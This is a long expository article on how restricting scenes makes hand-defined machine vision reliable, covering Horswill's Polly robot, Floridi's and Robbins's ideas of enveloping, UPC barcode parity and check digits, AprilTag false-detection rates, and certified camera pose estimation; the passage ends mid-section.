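# Engineered environments where hand-defined machine vision works reliably

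## How restricting a scene lets a visual concept be written down

Machine vision uses cameras and computer programs to establish facts about a scene. A camera produces a grid of numbers, with one or more brightness values for each pixel, and a program has to turn that grid into a statement such as "a pedestrian is present" or "this is the product code 036000291452". Nobody has written a complete rule for identifying a pedestrian from pixels. People wear long coats, sit in wheelchairs and step out from behind vans, so any rule about outlines or colours misses some of them and wrongly includes some other objects, such as lamp posts. The product code does have a complete rule, because a published standard defines which pattern of dark and light bars stands for each digit. Two people who measured the same printed bars would therefore agree on the code.

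A *hand-defined detector* is a vision program that uses a rule people wrote to decide what counts as the object. A *learned detector*, usually a neural network, gets its rule by fitting to example images. For safety purposes, the two differ in their *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must output for every permitted input, against which someone can check it. "Answer yes exactly when a pedestrian is present" falls short of a specification because it refers to the street, while the program receives only pixels. To check the program, an engineer would need a rule for which of all possible pixel grids show a pedestrian, and nobody has that rule. A learned detector uses examples instead, often very well, but the examples don't determine the right answer for an image unlike any of them.

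The product code standard defines the printed strip, but a photograph of the strip may contain glare, blur or a crease. A barcode reader therefore relies on *environmental constraints*, properties of the scene that the detector's designers assume, such as fixed lighting or a flat floor. If people restrict the scene enough, they can write an exact, pixel-level rule for a useful visual concept. The limits of this approach matter most for machines that can hurt someone. Reshaping the surroundings might let people formally state and check the requirements for such a machine's perception, or it might only move the difficulty somewhere else.

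### Three ways to engineer a scene

An engineer can mark the object, control the viewing conditions, or transmit the fact so that no camera has to find it.

Marking means putting a pattern designed for cameras on an object. A barcode is one such pattern. Another is the *tag*, or fiducial marker, a printed pattern that a camera can find, identify and use to measure its own position. If a loading dock has a tag, nobody has to define what a loading dock looks like. However, the detector can't detect unmarked objects, which is tolerable for parcels but much less so for children.

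Controlling the viewing conditions means fixing the lamp, the background, the floor or the distance to the camera without changing the object. When a gauge on a production line images each part against a bright panel, "the part" can be defined as "the dark pixels". This works for unlabelled objects, but only within the space where the conditions hold.

A car doesn't need to recognize a stop sign visually if the sign's presence is transmitted to it. The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines sensors in the road that alert a car to an approaching stop sign, which a camera might miss behind mud or fog. Such a radio message from roadside equipment is called a *vehicle-to-infrastructure signal*. The car then relies on whoever runs the transmitter instead of on the sign being visible, and the transmitter has to be updated whenever a road crew moves a sign.

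### What a constraint buys

*Specialization of Perceptual Processes* (Horswill, 1994) gives the clearest account of why restricting a scene helps. It sets out to explain why a robot with a crude vision system worked in an ordinary office building, and in which other buildings it would work. Ian Horswill built the robot, Polly, in the early 1990s. It was a small mobile robot that wandered the seventh floor of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and offered tours to visitors. Polly cost less than $20,000 and steered by a single black-and-white camera, whose pictures its program shrank to 64 by 48 pixels and processed fifteen times a second.

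The explanation treats a specialised program as an optimised version of a general one. Suppose an animal has to detect other animals. It could use shape, colour and smell. If nothing lifeless in its surroundings ever moves, it could also treat all motion as an animal, and in those surroundings the cheap method and the expensive one give the same behaviour. Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, makes this exact. Two mechanisms are *conditionally equivalent* given a constraint C if they behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies C. A mechanism's *habitat* is the set of environments in which it works. Take a general mechanism g and transform it one step at a time into a specialised mechanism s, where each step preserves behaviour given some constraint C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ. Then

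H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

The specialised mechanism works wherever the general one works and all the constraints hold. It may also work elsewhere, because a constraint can be stricter than necessary. Each constraint corresponds to one simplification, so an engineer who finds that a new building violates C₂ knows which part of the program to replace and which parts to keep.

Polly's central problem was to decide whether there was more free floor on its left or its right. A general method finds distinctive features in the images from two cameras, matches them, computes the distance to each from its shift between the two views, and projects the result onto the floor. Horswill simplifies this in three steps to a method that needs far less computation.

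The program only compares left with right, so it does not need distances in metres. It can use any quantity that always increases with distance, because comparing two values of that quantity gives the same result as comparing the distances. This step depends on the task and does not require the building to have any particular features.

Next, height in the image can serve as that quantity, provided the floor is flat and the obstacles rest on it. Put a camera at height h above the floor and tilt it down by an angle θ, with a lens of focal length f. A point on the floor at forward distance n then appears at image height

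y(n) = f (n sin θ − h cos θ) / (n cos θ + h sin θ)

and the rate at which y changes with n works out as f h / (n cos θ + h sin θ)². That is positive for any camera above the floor, so farther points always appear higher up. For a level camera 0.6 metres up, floor points at one, two and four metres lie 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 focal lengths below the horizon. The spacing is uneven, but the order is right, and the order is all that the comparison uses.

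Horswill's ground-plane constraint requires each object to be completely in view. Its outline, projected straight down, must also coincide with the area where it touches the floor, so a pyramid must rest on its base, not its point, to qualify. The constraint excludes overhangs because the program would overestimate their distance, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. With a camera 0.6 metres above the floor, a shelf edge 0.3 metres high and one metre away falls on the same pixel as a patch of floor two metres away, so the program would judge the shelf to be twice as far away as it is.

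The remaining job is to tell floor from obstacle. This can be arbitrarily hard in general, with awkward obstacles such as Horswill's examples of chameleons and snipers. But the laboratory's carpet had no visible texture, so a program can treat any pixel that differs noticeably from its neighbours as part of an obstacle. It starts at the bottom of each image column, moves up until it meets such a pixel, and uses the number of pixels it passed as a measure of the free space in that direction. The robot turns towards the columns with more free space.

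Horswill also offers a proof for this last substitution. If the carpet has no markings coarser than a certain grain, every object does have coarser markings, the light is even and nothing is too close to the camera, then a filter that responds only to coarse patterns separates objects from carpet. The argument about the carpet is sound because distance and slant only make a pattern look finer. But a distant object's markings also look finer and may fall outside the range to which the filter responds, so the lemma seems to need a further condition on how coarse those markings are or how far away the object may be. In practice, an object's outline usually reveals it. Still, the omission concerns *missed detections*, failures to report something that is there, which are the errors a robot's passengers or neighbours would care about.

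### What broke

Horswill took Polly to other floors and to Brown University without changing any parameters, and also let it run laps at home for up to an hour and a half at a time. The failures line up with the assumptions. (A *false detection* is a report of something that is not there.)

| Assumption | What violated it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is flat | A downward staircase at Brown | Unknown: Horswill did not dare to test it |
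| The floor has no visible texture | Shiny linoleum that mirrored the ceiling lights; seams between carpets | False detections; reflections could make the robot back into a wall |
| Objects differ in brightness from the floor | Furniture that matched the carpet in a black-and-white image | Missed detections |
| The light is even | Shafts of morning sun through open office doors | False detections; the robot halted, and once grazed a doorway while looking for a way round |
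| The light is strong enough | Dim corridors at Brown | Missed detections; the robot sometimes drove into walls |

Most of these errors made the robot stop unnecessarily, which is why Horswill calls the system conservative. The rest were collisions. The evidence is informal, consisting of a log and a list of incidents with no count of obstacles met and missed, so it shows how the program fails in each case but not how often it fails.

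Polly also had a hand-defined detector for people. Its camera looked down, so the program searched for legs, which it defined as tall, narrow, symmetric regions that stood out from the background. Chair legs also met that definition, so Horswill let the robot offer tours only in corridors, where chairs were rare. The detector missed people leaning against walls, but Horswill accepted this because they probably did not want a tour. Visitors accepted the offer by waving a foot, and the program counted any motion in the picture as a wave. In the first recorded trial, the visitor misheard the robot and shuffled out of the way, so the program registered a wave and the robot gave a tour. An explicit definition can still pick out the wrong things. These shortcuts are reasonable for a tour guide, but they would be defects in a vehicle that has to brake for people, even in the same building with the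 same code.

### Finding constraints and building them

Horswill stresses in *Polly*, a short account of the robot, that it did its job in real, unmodified surroundings. Office buildings have flat floors, plain or regularly patterned carpets, controlled lighting and narrow corridors because those suit people. The designer's work was to notice these properties and use them. The same properties let Polly run on every carpeted floor of its building where Horswill tried it, including the seventh. An environmental constraint can therefore be found as well as built, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

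The log of the last endurance run shows that the environment was not strictly unmodified. Before starting, Horswill cleared a channel through a room that workmen had rearranged. Twenty minutes later the robot was still veering off at one spot, where new, dimmer ceiling lights had left a shadow, so Horswill placed an obstacle opposite the shadow to keep it on course. Sunlight from offices stopped the robot twice, and closing the doors fixed this. Later Horswill rearranged the room again to make it more like a corridor. A found constraint lasts only as long as the people who use the building happen to maintain it, after which someone has to modify the environment to restore it.

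The constraints a system relies on can be hard to identify. Polly's vision system depends on a flat floor, but this assumption appears nowhere in its source code. Horswill analysed the finished system and listed ten constraints. One of them, for a nodding-head detector that was never used on the working robot, is effectively that nobody nearby is playing with a yo-yo. Horswill warns that hidden assumptions are hard to find because designers tend to choose test data that fit them. The general two-camera method also has hidden assumptions. It finds no features to match on a blank carpet and identifies the floor correctly only by assuming that featureless regions are flat, so it could overlook a cliff in a featureless surface. In Horswill's view, truly general systems are extremely rare. If that is right, a learned detector also works only in certain environments, and the advantage of a hand-defined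 detector is that those environments are easier to specify.

### Enveloping as a trend and as a rule

The philosopher Luciano Floridi believes whole societies are doing what Horswill did with one corridor. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) extends the word to all the ways people adapt the world to the limited abilities of machines, and says they have been "enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it". On his account, driverless vehicles were getting around with less trouble because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because anyone had built real intelligence.

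The standard example is the dishwasher. Manufacturers build a waterproof box in which spraying hot water is enough, rather than a humanoid robot that washes plates at a sink. Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, explains this by distinguishing difficulty, the skill a task demands, from complexity, the amount of computation it takes. Machines cope well with complexity but badly with difficulty, so engineers do best to redesign the setting to turn a difficult task into a complex one. Amazon's warehouses, designed around robotic shelves, are an example. Floridi expects driverless cars to become a commodity once people can envelop the roads, meaning adapt them to the cars. He finds an autonomous shuttle plausible at an airport, but not as a country village's school bus, whose driver must cope with snow and missing signals.

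Floridi's description holds up fairly well, but his forecast about cars has proved only partly right. Waymo has since carried paying passengers without a driver on city streets that nobody rebuilt for its cars, which counts against the forecast. But the company selected and mapped those districts beforehand, so its cars still seem to depend on finding a suitable environment.

People keep adapting the world to machines, which shows that doing so is worthwhile, but the examples do not show whether the adapted world is safe. A dishwasher's closed box keeps hands away from hot water, but a box with a broken latch would still be an envelope in Floridi's sense. Floridi does not claim that envelopes are safe. The 2011 essay warns that technologies may force people to adapt to them because that is the only way to make things work. Floridi (2013) lists signs of the trend, such as growing numbers of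 sensors and radio-frequency tags, and leaves its benefits and risks as open questions.

Robbins turns Floridi's account of when machines succeed into a principle for regulation, with envelopment as the condition for a machine to be acceptable. On this view, regulators need not require a neural network to be explainable, so long as they know its training data, possible inputs, function, possible outputs and the boundaries within which it operates. A program that plays the board game Go can be completely opaque, because the worst it can do is make a bad legal move. A robot vacuum cleaner confined to one floor of a home is acceptable because its owner can inspect that floor for hazards. A guide robot for blind people in the open street is a much harder case, because nobody can list everything it will encounter.

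Robbins applies the test to driverless cars. A proper envelope for them would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, make every sign and painted line emit a signal, and prevent the cars from leaving the zone. If that is too hard or too costly to build, Robbins argues, using the cars is unethical. One objection is that they might still kill fewer people than human drivers do, and Robbins reports Elon Musk's charge that critics of autonomous cars are "killing people". Robbins answers that no such calculation removes what is disturbing about a car that may, for reasons nobody knows, steer into a pedestrian or a barrier. This will not persuade readers who think the number of deaths should decide the matter.

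The condition that the inputs be known has a weakness in machine vision, because knowing the inputs can mean very different things. One of Robbins's approved cases is a classifier of skin moles, whose input is "a picture of a mole". That phrase is itself a visual concept without a written rule, so no one could check exactly which images the envelope covered. Robbins notes that such classifiers have done poorly on dark skin because their training images came mostly from fair-skinned patients. Horswill's constraints are narrower and more useful here, because a person can walk down a corridor and see whether the carpet is plain. Robbins also concedes that an enveloped machine may be very bad at its job, and that the envelope may itself be unethical, for example if public money goes to roads for driverless cars while everyone else's roads crumble.

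### Who keeps the constraint true

A proof about a hand-defined detector has the form "if the constraint holds, the output is correct". If the proof is sound and the program runs as written, the probability of a wrong output is at most the probability that the constraint fails. The proof is useful because it rules out program errors in every scene that meets the constraint, but studying the program can't show how often scenes will violate it. For example, if the constraint is that no sunlight falls across a corridor, how often it fails depends on the weather and on whether people leave their doors open.

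Some person or device therefore has to ensure the constraint, and the proof does not specify which. A building owner, a maintenance crew or a road authority can do it, or the machine can check the constraint itself and stop when the check fails. Polly had a small check of this last kind. Its edge detection was unreliable in the dark, so the program treated any sufficiently dark pixel as an obstacle, which kept the robot out of places where it could not tell whether the way was clear. When the dimmer lights were installed, this rule made the robot swerve off course. Horswill tried lowering the darkness threshold, which stopped the swerving, but the robot then failed to halt for dark obstacles in dark areas. The only remedies left seemed to be a more sensitive camera or brighter lights.

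## Barcodes and square tags: error rates that can be calculated

Polly's rule about dark pixels could detect only a poor view. The designer of a printed code can do better, because they can choose the pattern as well as the program that reads it. A well-chosen pattern includes redundant marks, which are determined by the other marks, so the program can check whether its measurements form a valid code. Anyone who assumes a model of how errors arise can then calculate, by counting, how often a wrong reading would pass this check.

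### Seven modules to a digit

The Universal Product Code is the twelve-digit barcode on groceries. ISO/IEC's *EAN/UPC bar code symbology specification* (2025), the current international standard, defines it and a related thirteen-digit code. Every bar and space is a whole number of *modules* wide, and a module is nominally 0.33 mm. Each end has a guard pattern of a bar, a space and a bar, each one module wide, which marks where the digits begin and gives the scanner a first measure of the module. A five-module guard separates the two halves, which hold six digits each. A blank *quiet zone* at least nine modules wide at each end separates the code from other printing. Without the quiet zones, the symbol is 95 modules wide, with 84 for digits and 11 for guards.

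Each digit takes up seven modules, divided into two bars and two spaces. In the left half, a digit begins with a space and ends with a bar, so it has three internal edges. These edges fall on three of the six boundaries between modules, which gives (6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20 possible patterns. No bar or space can be wider than four modules, because the other three need at least one module each.

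The patterns also split evenly between those with an odd number of dark modules and those with an even number. With k dark modules, there are k − 1 ways to form two bars, and the 7 − k light modules can form two spaces in 6 − k ways. This gives (k − 1)(6 − k) patterns, which is 4, 6, 6 and 4 for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ten patterns therefore have an odd number of dark modules (6 + 4) and ten have an even number (4 + 6).

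The designers used all of them. The left half of a product code uses the ten odd patterns. The right half uses the same widths with black and white exchanged, which makes every dark total even, and a scan from the right-hand end reads these digits as the ten even patterns. A reader that starts at either outer guard can therefore tell from the first digit which end it started from. This mattered for early supermarket scanners because, as Eastman explains in *Brief History of Barcode Scanning*, their laser swept an X across the packet, so one sweep might cross only the left half and the next only the right. The differences between the halves let the scanner join them in the correct order.

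Because every pattern is used, a damaged digit that still has two bars and two spaces always matches some digit in one of the sets, so the reader can't reject it for its shape alone. The protection comes from parity, which is whether a digit has an odd or even number of dark modules. If one edge inside a digit moves by one module, a bar gains or loses one dark module, so an odd pattern becomes even and the reader rejects a left half that contains it. In the thirteen-digit code, the left half mixes odd and even patterns, and their arrangement encodes the extra digit. A single parity change is still detectable there because, in ISO/IEC's table, every arrangement for a leading digit from 1 to 9 has exactly three even patterns out of six. The change leaves two or four even patterns, which matches no arrangement in the table.

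Two errors in the same digit can turn it into another valid digit. If the first bar of a left-half 1 moves one module to the right, the result is a valid 0, and if it moves one module to the left, the result is a valid 5. The *Hamming distance* between two codes of equal length is the number of bits in which they differ. With light as 0 and dark as 1, the digit 0 is 0001101 and the digit 1 is 0011001, so their Hamming distance is two.

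### The check digit

The twelfth digit, called the check digit, catches many of the errors that parity misses. The calculation multiplies the sum of the digits in the odd positions by three, then adds the digits in the even positions. The check digit brings this total up to a multiple of ten. For 03600029145, the digits in the odd positions (0, 6, 0, 2, 1 and 5) add up to 14, and those in the even positions (3, 0, 0, 9 and 4) add up to 16. Then 3 × 14 + 16 = 58, so the check digit is 2 and the full code is 036000291452. According to *AIDC validation rules*, a chapter of the industry's general specifications, barcode readers perform this test automatically.

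The test catches every error in a single digit. If one digit changes by d, a nonzero whole number between −9 and 9, the total changes by d or 3d. Neither is a multiple of ten, because d is not and 3 shares no factor greater than 1 with 10. The new total is then not a multiple of ten, so the reader rejects the code.

The test misses some swaps of neighbouring digits. If a and b trade places, their contribution changes from 3a + b to 3b + a, a difference of 2(b − a). For two different digits, that is a multiple of ten exactly when they differ by 5, so the test misses a swap of 2 and 7. Ten of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits differ by 5, and the test catches swaps of the other eight-ninths.

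Scanners don't swap digits as typists do. Their characteristic failure is a *misread*, in which a real code is decoded as a different valid code. When the code has a check digit, a misread requires at least two wrong digits. If the wrong values were random, one double error in nine would pass the check, because for any first error exactly one of the nine possible second errors cancels it. Real errors aren't random in this way, because they depend on how the scanner reads the code.

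### From edges to digits

A barcode reader gets a signal that rises and falls as the scan crosses light and dark stripes. Most readers of this kind of code measure the distance between similar edges, such as the left edges of neighboring bars, rather than the width of each bar. Ink tends to spread, which widens every bar and narrows every space, but if it shifts every left edge by the same amount, the distance between left edges stays the same.

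For each left-half digit, the reader measures the distance between the starts of the two bars and the distance between their ends. It divides each distance by the width of the whole digit, multiplies by seven and rounds to a whole number of modules. Dividing by the digit's width removes the effect of print size and distance from the scanner. Hudak's *zbar* provides source code for a reader that applies this method to each group of two bars and two spaces.

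| Digit | Space, bar, space, bar | Dark modules | Start to start | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 1, 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 3, 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

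The widths come from ISO/IEC's table, and the last three columns are sums of those widths. The two distances add up to an odd number in every row, so the barcode reader can check parity without measuring any bar. But 1 and 7 have the same pair of distances, as do 2 and 8, so the barcode reader must use bar width, which ink distorts, to tell them apart.

Suppose a press lays down so much ink that every bar grows by more than half a module, about 0.17 mm at nominal size. A reader that doesn't correct for this reads each 1 in the left half as a 7. In the right half, bars and spaces are swapped and the 1 has the wider bars, so a 7 is read as a 1. The code 031000790455 is therefore read as 037000190455. The digits in the odd positions still add up to 13, so the check digit 5 is correct for both codes. Two errors with a shared cause like this are much more likely to cancel than two independent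 errors, which would cancel one time in nine.

A scanner can measure ink spread by comparing the guard bars with the guard spaces, then correct for it. *Decoding method for multicharacter labels* (Laurer and Stokes, 1983), an IBM patent document, describes giving both members of an ambiguous pair one provisional value and then choosing between them by majority vote. Voting helps when individual readings err at random, but not when a printing fault shifts every reading the same way. George Laurer, who led the design of the symbol, later admitted that these four digits caused most of the scanners' read errors.

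The product code seems more prone to misreading than other barcodes. In Ohio University's *Code 16K and Code 49 Data Integrity Test*, a robot moved printed codes under four laser scanners. The codes were on surfaces shaped like wristbands, pill bottles, test tubes and flat packages. The scanners read 69 million characters in five kinds of code and made 23 errors, 21 of them in product codes. The estimated rate for product codes was between one error in 394,000 characters and one in 800,000, or roughly one wrong code in every 33,000 to 67,000 readings. Code 128, a barcode common in logistics, had one error, and even its worst-case estimate was one in 2.8 million characters. The difference is consistent with the product code having no unused patterns, although the print quality of the samples may also have contributed.

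### Grading the print

Once a scanner has located the edges of the bars, the definition of each digit is exact. Whether it can locate them depends on the print, which industry treats as a testable environmental constraint. ISO's *Labelling and direct product marking with linear bar code and two-dimensional symbols* (2026) refers to separate tests for striped codes (ISO/IEC 15416) and two-dimensional codes (ISO/IEC 15415). For a striped code, an instrument called a verifier shines light of a set colour on the print and records the reflected brightness along several lines. It grades each line for properties such as the contrast between bars and spaces, the sharpness of the edges, and spots or gaps in the ink.

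One of the grades, decodability, measures how far the printed widths are from the point where the standard decoding method would misread one digit as another. Each line receives the lowest of its grades, so strong contrast can't make up for badly placed edges. The symbol's grade is the average over the lines.

GS1 (2022), the association that administers product numbers, sets a minimum print-quality grade for barcodes on goods sold at shop checkouts, along with quiet zones and a smallest permitted module of 0.264 mm. A printer can therefore check that labels comply before the goods leave the factory. The grade does not account for creases or frost that appear later, or show whether a label is on the right packet. The standard defines the number encoded in the bars, but whoever applies the label must match that number to the contents, and a mismatch matters more in a hospital than in a shop.

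### Correcting errors

A check digit only lets a reader reject a bad reading. Two-dimensional codes such as QR Code and DataMatrix add Reed–Solomon error correction, which can recover the original message from damaged print. The encoder treats k data values as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 and prints n numbers that amount to its values at n different points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any two valid codes differ in at least n − k + 1 places. With three data values and seven printed ones, they differ in at least five. If damage changes any two of the seven, the result is still closer to the original than to any other valid code, so the reader can restore the original.

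In a QR Code, each printed value occupies eight cells, so a stain that ruins all eight counts as one error. This suits real damage, which tends to come in patches. But error correction also makes false detections more likely, because a meaningless arrangement of light and dark might match one of the damaged patterns that the scanner can repair. This added risk is easy to calculate for square tags.

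### How AprilTag finds a square

A tag often has to be read in harder conditions than a barcode at a checkout, where a person or a conveyor belt brings the code to the scanner. The tag may be far away, at an angle, half in shadow and surrounded by clutter. To stay readable, it carries much less information, often just an identity number.

An early system called ARToolkit put a picture, such as the letter A, inside a black square and compared it with a set of stored pictures. Adding pictures to the set slowed the search and made two of them easier to confuse. A later system, ARTag, replaced the picture with a grid of black and white cells that represent bits, some of which are used to detect and correct errors. AprilTag, which Edwin Olson developed at the University of Michigan, uses the same design with a stronger code. *AprilTag 2*, by Wang and Olson, describes the second version of its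 detector, which consists entirely of rules that a person can read.

The program first turns the grey image into black and white. It divides the image into tiles of 4 by 4 pixels and sets a threshold for each, because a single threshold for the whole image would fail wherever a shadow fell across it. Each threshold is halfway between the darkest and brightest values in the tile and its eight neighbours. Where those two values are nearly the same, the program ignores the area, since a tag without contrast is unreadable.

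Next, the program joins touching pixels of the same colour into regions and numbers each region. Wherever a black region meets a white one, it groups the points along their shared boundary into a cluster labelled with the two region numbers. These labels help keep small tags separate. When the black borders of two tags far from the camera have only one white pixel between them, that pixel can belong to both clusters. A program that only followed edge pixels would merge the two outlines and detect neither tag.

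The program then tries to fit a four-sided figure to each cluster. It sorts the points by their angle around the centre, slides a window along them and fits a straight line to the points inside the window. The line fits well along a side and badly at a corner, so the worst fits mark likely corners. The program tries every set of four likely corners and keeps the set whose sides fit best. It rejects the figure if the fit is poor or the angles are too far from 90°. Light switches, highlights on shiny surfaces and single cells inside a tag get past this stage because they are four-sided too.

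Four corners are enough to work out how the flat printed square maps onto the image. The mapping is a 3 × 3 matrix whose overall scale doesn't matter, which leaves eight unknown numbers, and each corner supplies two equations. The program uses the matrix to find the middle of every cell. If it also has the camera's focal length and the tag's printed size, it can use the same matrix to calculate the tag's *pose*, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera.

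The program now has to read each cell as a 0 or a 1, but a shadow across the tag can make a white cell darker than a black one elsewhere. *AprilTag*, Olson's paper on the original system, solves this with the tag's border, whose colours are known in advance. The program fits I(x, y) = Ax + Bxy + Cy + D to the brightness of the white border, and separately to that of the black border. It then sets the threshold for each cell halfway between the two brightnesses predicted there.

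In the last step, the program looks up the bits it has read from the square in a table, trying each of the four possible orientations. Before processing any images, it fills this table with every valid code and every pattern that differs from a valid code in one or two bits. If none of the four orientations is in the table, the program discards the square.

Users shaped some of these choices. Wang and Olson found that most users switched error correction off, and they knew of nobody who accepted more than two wrong bits. Wang and Olson also dropped the original detector's support for tags with partly covered borders, because it took time and produced more false candidates. A thumb over the edge of a tag is now likely to cause a missed detection. This trade-off makes sense in a laboratory, where a false tag can ruin a recording and a missed tag is usually detected in the next frame. Whether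 it makes sense in a vehicle depends on what the vehicle does when it finds no tag.

### Codes that stay far apart

The choice of codes determines how many wrong bits it takes to mistake one tag for another. If the smallest Hamming distance between any two codes is D and the reader corrects up to t wrong bits, a misread takes at least D − t wrong bits. Olson gives ARTag's smallest distance as 4, among 2,046 codes of 36 bits, so with one bit of correction, three wrong bits could be enough to cause a misread.

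AprilTag searches for codes with larger distances between them. The search starts from an arbitrary 36-bit number and generates candidates by repeatedly adding a large prime and keeping only the last 36 bits. It accepts a candidate if it is at least the required distance from every code already accepted. The test covers all four rotations because a square has no visible top, so a tag on its side could otherwise be mistaken for a different upright tag. The search for a family of this size can take several days of computing, but it only has to be done once.

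A second test removes simple patterns, such as an all-black tag, because plain black squares are common in buildings. Olson counts the rectangles needed to draw a pattern, laying one on top of another. A solid square takes one, and a black-white-black stripe takes two. The search typically rejects anything that takes fewer than ten. For the third version of AprilTag, *Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, by Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson, replaced this measure with a count of neighbouring cells that differ in colour. Both measures rely on the idea that neighbouring patches in natural scenes tend to be alike.

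Requiring a greater distance between codes leaves fewer codes available. Olson's search found only 27 codes of 36 bits at a distance of 15. The widely used 36h11 family, with 36 bits and a distance of 11, has 587 codes, according to Krogius and colleagues. If the decoder corrects up to two wrong bits, at least nine bits must be wrong before one tag in this family can be mistaken for another.

Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. There are about 94 million ways to choose nine bits out of 36, so the chance of nine or more errors is below 94 million × 0.01⁹, or less than one in ten billion. Under the same assumption, a reader that required a perfect match would miss 30% of tags, but correcting up to two wrong bits would reduce that to about 0.6%.

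### The chance that background passes for a tag

Unlike a misread, which starts from a real tag, a false detection occurs when something else, such as a window or a light switch, happens to contain a bit pattern the reader accepts. Its probability is the number of accepted patterns divided by the number of possible patterns.

With two bits of correction, each code matches itself, 36 patterns with one wrong bit, and (36 × 35) / 2 = 630 patterns with two, for a total of 667. No pattern matches two codes, because any two codes differ by at least 11 bits. The family therefore matches 587 × 667 = 391,529 patterns out of 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion. A candidate square containing random bits would be accepted as a tag 0.00057% of the time, which is the theoretical rate that Wang and Olson give.

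That figure is for one orientation, but the detector tries each square in four. Each orientation is another chance to match, so the detector's actual rate is about four times as high, or 0.0023%.

| Wrong bits allowed | Patterns accepted per code | False detection per candidate, one orientation | Four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 117 million | 1 in 29 million |
| 1 | 37 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 790,000 |
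| 2 | 667 | 1 in 176,000 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 3 | 7,807 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 3,700 |

Even a low error rate per candidate can produce frequent false tags when each image contains many candidates. In Wang and Olson's collection of ordinary photographs, the detector found about 32 candidate squares per image. On this calculation, a camera processing 30 new scenes of that kind per second would report a false tag about every 45 seconds with two-bit correction and about every eight hours without correction. If the machine needed only one particular tag, such as the one on its charging station, and ignored the other 586, the eight hours would become about 200 days, with no change to the camera or the tag.

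These calculations treat the bits inside a background square as random, but window panes, keyboards and ventilation grilles have regular patterns, and a plain surface gives the same value in every cell. Designers search for complex codes because natural patterns should rarely match them, and on photographs without tags the measured rate was lower than the calculated one. But the calculated rate is not a proven upper limit. A tiled wall that happened to match a code would match it in frame after frame, so requiring the same tag in two consecutive frames gives less protection than squaring the probability would suggest. A tag that somebody has printed and stuck in the wrong place will also pass every time.

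### Missed tags and damage that comes in patches

The arithmetic is much less useful for predicting missed detections. The 30% and 0.6% above assume that the program has already found the square, and they use an error rate chosen for illustration. The program can lose a tag at any earlier stage, for instance because blur has merged its border with the background or a steep viewing angle has squashed its corners too far from 90°. The chance of this depends on the lens, the light, the distance and the speed of the camera, which are not part of the code, so a larger Hamming distance doesn't prevent these misses.

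The assumption of independent errors also fails for most real damage. For example, a strip of glare can turn a whole column of six cells white. A column has three black cells on average, so the glare typically creates three wrong bits, one more than the reader will correct. Under the 1% assumption, three particular bits go wrong together once in a million readings, but a ceiling light reflecting off a glossy label can cause these errors in every frame for as long as the robot stands there. The reader will probably miss the tag rather than misread it, because a misread requires nine wrong bits. Matt paper would probably prevent the glare.

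## Proofs from known shapes: locating a camera from a sign or runway marking

A program that has found the four corners of a tag can calculate the camera's pose, but it gives no limit on the error in that pose. A robot that must stay half a metre from a wall needs that limit too. Researchers in Munich and at Irvine, California, have worked out how to compute it from existing shapes, such as road signs and runway markings. Published standards fix the dimensions of these shapes, much as the barcode standard fixes the widths of the bars. Anyone who has those dimensions and the camera's optical properties can calculate the image that each pose would produce. Finding the pose from an image is then a mathematical problem with a right answer, and an engineer can try to prove that a program solves it.

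The goal is a *certified estimate*, a set of values proved to contain the true one if stated assumptions hold. The set of all possible poses meets that definition, so a useful method must also make the set small.

### How a flat shape becomes an image

The proofs use the pinhole model of a camera, in which light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one tiny hole to the sensor. Let p be a point on a sign, measured from the sign's centre. A rotation R and a shift t convert it into coordinates measured from the camera:

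(X, Y, Z) = R p + t

Z is the distance straight ahead of the camera. The point appears in the image at column u and row v:

u = f X / Z + w / 2  and  v = f Y / Z + h / 2

Here w and h are the width and height of the image and f is the focal length of the lens, all in pixels.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 533.33 pixels takes a 640 by 480 pixel image of a square sign 40 cm wide, which faces the camera from one metre away. The sign's lower right corner has X = 0.2, Y = 0.2 and Z = 1, so it appears at column 426.7 and row 346.7, and the whole sign is 213 pixels wide. At two metres it would be half as wide. If the sign is instead turned by 30° about its vertical axis, so that its right edge is 0.9 metres away and its left edge 1.1 metres, the right edge is 237 pixels tall and the left edge 194. The outline therefore depends on both the sign's distance and its orientation, and a program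 can use it to work out both.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) describes more complicated targets as unions of flat convex polygons, which have no dents. An octagonal border, for example, splits into eight four-sided pieces. Straight edges stay straight in a pinhole image, so a program only has to project the corners of each piece and join them up. A pixel is on if any projected piece touches it and off otherwise. The rule for the image can be complete because the model leaves out colour, texture and shading.

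### From an image back to a set of poses

A pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and no program can try every combination. Ladner and colleagues instead divide the space of poses into boxes, each covering an interval of values for each of the six numbers. Most of the work on these boxes happens before the camera records anything.

For each box, the program calculates where each corner of the target could appear. It replaces the curved sine and cosine functions in the rotation with straight lines, each with an error margin. For angles between 30° and 90°, sin x stays within about 0.06 of 0.4851x + 0.2981, with x in radians. The program carries these terms through the whole projection and tracks which pose number each one came from. This gives a region of the image for each corner and a record of how the corner moves within it as the pose changes. If the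 error margins are too large compared with the straight-line part, the program splits the box and tries again.

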